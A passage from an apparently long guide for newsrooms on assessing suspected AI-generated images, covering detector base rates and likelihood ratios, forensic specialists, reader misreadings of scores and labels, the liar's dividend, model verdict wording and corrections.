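No newsroom knows what share of its incoming pictures is fake, so the 5% is a guess, and so is every result based on it. The available counts don't solve the problem. In 2024, WITNESS staff wrote for GIJN that most misleading footage online, apart from audio, had the wrong date or place attached or had been edited with older software. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), an automated count, found AI involved in 291 of 867 fact-checked claims in April 2026, or 34%. But fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful, so the share among ordinary incoming pictures is probably much lower. The share also changes quickly. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) describes a rise over a single year.

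The objection is a good reason not to publish a single precise figure, but calculating the probability for a range of base rates can still show how far to trust a result. *AI Detectors are Poor Western Blot Classifiers* (2024) did this for laboratory images of proteins, which journal editors have to check for fakery. It calculated the chance that an image flagged by each of three tools was fake, at base rates from 0 to 50%. In one set of images, even at a base rate of 10%, an image flagged by the best tool had only a 19% chance of being fake. An editor could see that these flags were weak evidence without knowing the true base rate.

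The next table does the same with the rates from Yu and colleagues. Each entry is the chance that the picture is fake, given the result.

| Base rate | Gemini: "fake" | Average detector: "fake" | Gemini: "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 67% | 11% | 2% |
| 20% | 91% | 37% | 9% |
| 50% | 97% | 70% | 29% |

A flag from the average detector isn't enough to accuse anyone at any base rate in the table. Whether a flag from Gemini is strong enough depends on the base rate. For Gemini's flag to mean a 95% chance that a picture is fake, about a third of comparable pictures would have to be fake already, compared with 89% for the average detector. An editor who doesn't know the base rate can often still judge whether a third is plausible for the picture's source.

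The base rate should reflect what the desk knew before the checks, such as the source's record. An editor who raises it because the hands look odd and then multiplies by a ratio for the odd hands counts the same evidence twice.

### When to call a specialist

A specialist is most useful when the plausible results range from "probably genuine" to "probably fake" and a mistake would do serious harm. WITNESS launched one service for such cases, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, in March 2023. It connects journalists and fact-checkers with media forensics experts when suspect material could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*. WITNESS's *News and Events* reports that the organisation set up the first regional version in Brazil, ahead of the October 2026 election.

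The experts have better tools than the public. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, describes a Mexican case in which journalists ran an original photograph and a manipulated version through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one tool identified the original as manipulated. The Force's experts established which picture was fake.

Better tools aren't always enough, however. According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, some of the most advanced detectors gave no reliable result in 36% of the Force's cases, and in 33% the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts. Only 5% of the cases were images, while 64% were audio, so the figures are weak evidence about photographs. But detectors disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier supposedly giving a Nazi salute, and the analysts reached a conclusion through manual checks and further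 image analysis.

Specialists can also report their findings as likelihood ratios, which the newsroom can combine with its own base rate. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) explains that forensic practice favours these ratios because they separate the examiner's evidence from the decision. The newsroom should ask which claim the ratio concerns and whether the specialist already took the picture's source or caption into account, so that it doesn't count that information twice.

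Proving that a picture is genuine is harder, even for specialists. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, the Force's experts confirmed that it was authentic but had difficulty producing evidence for this. Some of the experts decline a case if the file is too poor for a reliable answer, so the newsroom should send the best copy it has, along with any original and other pictures from the same source.

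## Tell readers what was found

An editor who knows the assumptions behind a probability can use it sensibly, but readers usually see only a headline, a label or a screenshot of a tool's result. Some of the wrong conclusions they draw are easy to predict.

| Result | What readers may conclude | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "97% AI" | The picture is 97% certain to be fake, or AI made 97% of it | The picture scored high on one tool's scale |
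| "No watermark found" | The picture is genuine | The tool found none of the marks it can read |
| A red area on a heat map | Somebody altered that part | The software scored those pixels as unlike the rest |
| "Made or edited with AI" | The event never happened | An AI tool processed the file, perhaps only to brighten it |

Professionals have trouble too. According to anlen and Wojciak, fact-checkers frequently find a detector's confidence score difficult to interpret.

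### How people understand the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists have studied this problem for decades because jurors have to weigh fingerprint and DNA evidence. Under a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, examiners should report how strongly their findings support one explanation over another. According to slides that NIST, the US standards agency, published about the guideline, examiners should not give an opinion on which explanation is true.

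Laboratories often translate the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of evidence, into words. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives a scale based on the guideline. The table shows the scale's lower levels beside ratios from image checks.

| Likelihood ratio | Wording | Image check in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | A flag from the average detector on circulating images (2.4) |
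| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | A flag from Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same images (38) |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | A SynthID hit from OpenAI's checker (about 180) |

The scale continues up to "extremely strong support" for ratios of a million or more.

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how lay people understand such statements. When participants in one experiment read that evidence gave "weak or limited" support for a suspect's guilt, 64% treated it as evidence of innocence. Among people given a number instead, 13% made that mistake. Showing participants the whole scale reduced the share from 64% to 32%. *Perception problems of the verbal scale* (2014), a study of 400 volunteers, also found serious misunderstandings. A newsroom that wrote "one detector gives weak support for AI generation" could therefore persuade many readers that the picture is genuine.

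People often give a large likelihood ratio far less weight than its stated value. Researchers can measure this by asking for people's odds before and after they hear the ratio. Someone who moves from even odds to 9 to 1 has acted as if the ratio were 9. When the stated ratio was a million, the typical participant often acted as if it were less than 10. Some of this caution may be sensible. People gave the same number less weight when it described a shoe print instead of DNA, perhaps because they doubted that a shoe print could be so conclusive.

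Morrison and colleagues also suspect that people treat all ratios below about 100 much alike. If so, readers would be no more impressed by "38 times more likely" than by "twice as likely", although the difference matters a lot to an editor.

People also mistake the likelihood ratio for the final odds, ignoring the base rate. In one experiment, 93% of people who had read likelihood ratios failed to spot this error in a written statement. When people gave their own estimates, only 2% to 17% gave answers consistent with the error. Some of the 93% may have agreed with the statement because it sounded like one they had just read.

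Explaining what a likelihood ratio means helps people only a little. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert's testimony, with or without such an explanation. Excluding participants whose answers could have been right by accident, 7 of 232 people who heard the explanation used the ratio as the expert stated it, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it.

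Counts of past errors seem to work better than likelihood ratios. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, told 738 people about a fingerprint in a murder case. Some read a likelihood ratio, which ranged from 5 to at least 550,000. Others read how examiners had done in tests. In the strongest version, examiners had declared a match for 99 of 100 pairs of prints from the same person and for 1 of 100 pairs from different people.

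Participants' belief that the print was the defendant's rose much more steeply with the examiners' record than with the ratio. The design somewhat favoured this result, because the weakest record was no better than guessing, while even the weakest ratio was real evidence. But a second experiment, with 499 people, supports the same conclusion. People who read only a ratio of 5.5 million put the chance that the print was the defendant's at 84% on average, while those who also read that examiners were right only 63% of the time put it at 66%.

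All of this research is about crime evidence, so it applies to pictures only by analogy. It suggests that "in a test, this tool flagged 60 of every 100 fakes and 2 of every 100 genuine photographs" is better wording than "97% AI" or "38 times more likely". Readers still need to know something about the picture's source, because the counts don't show how common fakes are among pictures from that source.

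### What an AI label does to belief

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social media posts. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half had six AI-generated images and six made by people. One group saw no labels, one saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

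Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for, which were false claims illustrated with AI images. People rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, which mostly had no label. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

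Participants apparently took the label as a judgment on whether the claim was true, although it described only how the picture was made. They may also have assumed that the platform had checked every post and found nothing wrong with the unlabelled ones. That would help anyone who posts a genuine photograph or video with the wrong date or place, like the Los Angeles looting video that people passed off as footage from France.

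The experiment gives less information about genuine photographs wrongly labelled as AI. Each participant saw only two such posts, and the slight fall in belief in true claims could be due to chance. Even among people who saw only accurate labels, 67% thought that some AI images had gone unlabelled and 49% thought that some genuine pictures had been wrongly labelled. Still, 76% of all those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

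Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI, but took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to imply an intention to mislead. So neither of those last two words suits an innocent blur, such as the one in Ro Khanna's football picture. A newsroom can avoid much of the confusion by describing the picture and the claim separately, for example "genuine photograph, wrong city" or "AI illustration, true story".

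### Whether a fuller credit works better

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested an alternative to the single label. Creators on an experimental social media feed could list the AI technique they used and why, attach the source picture and mark the altered area. The feed also ran a detector and displayed its result and measured accuracy.

Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Their average credibility ratings, out of 5, were 1.53 for an image made entirely by AI, 2.33 for one made partly by AI and 4.27 for one made without AI. The images differed in other ways too, so the gap may have had causes other than the credits disclosing how they were made. In 26 of 135 judgements, viewers were comfortable with the credit but gave the image low trust. LeeYouk reasonably suggests that lower trust may be the right response to learning how an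 image was made.

Twelve of the 15 viewers believed the system could identify AI content accurately. In LeeYouk's own test, the detector caught 73 of 100 generated images but only 35 of 100 edited ones. The viewers had little chance to notice this weakness, because LeeYouk chose only AI images that the detector had flagged. One viewer did not understand the detector's test data but added, "It does appear very confident though."

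Credits are also only as accurate as the people who write them. LeeYouk gave 15 creators the same AI-generated picture of an airstrike, and only six marked nearly the whole image as AI-made. One wrongly described the technique as audio cleanup. Checkers should verify a credit as they would a caption.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fabricated. The excuse works because the public knows that convincing fakes exist. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who responds to a video of himself giving an unlawful order by claiming that somebody cloned his voice. The claim can help him in court even if the judges eventually reject it.

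*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability. The more common people think fakes are, the more readily they believe a denial. Suppose people believe that 10 of every 100 damaging recordings are fake. They then have a 10% doubt about each genuine recording, and that 10% is the dividend. If the makers of 80% of the 90 genuine recordings sign them, those 72 become hard to deny. The other 18 genuine recordings and the 10 fakes remain unsigned, so the doubt about an unsigned recording rises to 10 in 28, or 36%. Signing therefore protects those who do it but makes it easier to deny a genuine recording from someone who can't, such as a witness with an old phone.

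Experiments suggest that the liar's dividend is real but limited. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read about real scandals and invented responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling a story misinformation raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. These false claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap, so the claims may work better against video now.

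A case from Sudan is harder to interpret. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to a tweet in which the politician Ardol dismissed a genuine recording as AI-made. Most people rejected his claim because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not produce. People trusted his tweet less than one containing an actual deepfake, and were more uncertain about it. The distrust may mean only that they did not believe his denial, which would be a good result, but uncertainty is what someone who lies about a recording wants.

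Fakes may do some harm even when they fool no one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites evidence that false news persuades few people, and argues that the larger danger is that it gives people an excuse to disbelieve what is true. Newsrooms therefore have to explain why a genuine picture is genuine, as Emmanuelle Saliba, who left ABC News to join Hany Farid's company GetReal, says in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025). She describes a detector as only one layer of confirmation.

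### Writing the verdict

SWGDE asks examiners to report the features they observed and the limits of their method, and advises against numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation. A newsroom's base rate is a guess, so it is more honest to write "probably" and give the reasons than to write "93%". A short verdict can answer five questions, shown here for a picture Full Fact investigated of John Swinney in front of a billboard.

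1. What did the newsroom ask? It asked whether the event took place as shown, and whether AI had altered the picture.
2. What did it do? It compared the picture with agency photographs of the same event and put the question about AI to the party.
3. What did it find? The event took place, but the party had edited the picture, which showed a brighter billboard and garbled signs.
4. What could make the conclusion wrong? Different cameras and exposures could explain the brighter billboard, though not the garbled signs.
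5. What would change it? The unedited file, or a direct answer about AI, could settle which tool the party used.

Full Fact also pointed out that the party had not specifically answered the question about AI. This shows readers what is still unknown without implying that the party lied.

### Three model statements

The French riots picture of a woman with a "Refugees welcome here" sign is a confirmed edit with a known original. A good statement would read:

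> This photograph is not from the French riots, and somebody has altered it. The original, in a stock-photo archive, dates from June 2016 and shows a demonstration near the French embassy in London. The woman in the blue sweater is a different person in the original. A watermark shows that an AI tool processed the altered copy. We do not know who altered it. An older copy that shows this woman would change our conclusion.

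A bad version is "AI-generated: the 'Refugees welcome' protest never happened". The protest did happen, and most of the picture is a genuine photograph of it. A reader who found the 2016 original would reasonably decide that the fact-check was wrong. This version also leaves out the false date and place, which would have misled people even without the edit.

The invented picture of a burning ferry has no known original or watermark, but two detectors flagged it:

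> This picture is probably AI-generated, and we have found no evidence that a ferry caught fire in the harbour today. Two detection tools flagged it. In a test on images from the web, one tool wrongly flagged about 2 of every 100 genuine photographs and the other about 3. Six hours after the post appeared, we had found no other picture of a fire. A second photograph of the fire, or the original camera file, would change our view.

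A bad headline would be "Experts: ferry photo is 99% fake". No expert examined the photo, and 99% was the top of a range that began at 80%. Some readers will also think "99% fake" means that 99% of the picture is fake. Worst of all, if the picture were an AI-enhanced photograph of a real fire, the headline could lead people to ignore the fire.

The last case, also invented, is unresolved:

> We do not know whether this photograph is genuine. It appears to show a police officer kicking a man in the street on Friday. We have only a screenshot, and its quality is too poor for most tests. One detector flagged it and another did not, and neither result means much for a copy like this. The police confirmed that officers were there but did not answer our question about the kick. We have asked the person who posted the picture for the original file, and would like to hear from anyone else who was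 filming.

A bad version is "Doubts grow over police photo after AI tool flags it". It omits the tool that did not flag the picture, and it treats a failed check as evidence that the photo is fake. That helps the officer dismiss a picture that may be real, an effect known as the liar's dividend. "No evidence of AI found" would be just as misleading in the other direction.

### Whether to publish the score

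The best argument for publishing a detector's score is that others can check the work. Readers can run the same free tool in a minute, and a newsroom that leaves out an awkward result may seem to be hiding it. Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments also suggest that people can use an error record sensibly.

The case against publishing a detection tool's score is that people share screenshots of it without the explanation, as they did with the 96.9% result for Benjamin Netanyahu's café video. The score may also change when the company updates the tool or somebody uploads a different copy of the file. Even people who see the tool's accuracy figures may remember only that the result seemed certain, and Thompson and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a paragraph of explanation to correct that impression.

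The better compromise is for the newsroom to keep the score out of headlines, captions and social media posts and publish it in a methods note. The note should give the tool's name and version, the date, the threshold, which copy of the image was tested, and the tool's error counts on similar pictures. If no such counts exist, the score has no clear meaning, and the newsroom should say only that it ran the tool and did not rely on the result. It should also disclose any conflicting results.

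### Correcting a wrong verdict

A newsroom can mistake a fake picture for a genuine one, or a genuine one for a fake. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked which labelling error was worse, 48% of participants considered both equally bad, 34% chose leaving an AI image unlabelled and 17% chose wrongly labelling a genuine one. Editors have reason to worry more about wrongly calling a genuine picture fake than these participants did, because it harms an identifiable person and gives others an excuse to dismiss the evidence.

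Höltervennhoff and colleagues advise platforms to admit labelling errors openly and to provide a way to appeal. Meta instead changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly marked their pictures. The new wording is less likely to be wrong, partly because it is less informative.

A newsroom should put the correction at the top of the original page, keep the address the same and leave the old verdict visible beneath it. LeeYouk's feed handles credits this way, with a history that preserves the first version and every later change. The correction should name the error and its cause:

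> On Monday we called this photograph AI-generated. We were wrong. The photographer has shown us the original file and the frames taken just before and after it. We relied on a detector that wrongly treated the blurred background as a sign of AI. We have apologised to her.

The correction also has to reach the people who saw the mistake. The false accusation against Paul Hansen's prize-winning photograph spread much further than the clarification. The newsroom should therefore reply under each of its own posts, contact outlets that repeated the verdict and ask platforms to remove any label based on it. It should give the photographer a plain statement to show anyone who still doubts the picture. If a tool caused the error, the newsroom should also recheck earlier verdicts that relied on it.
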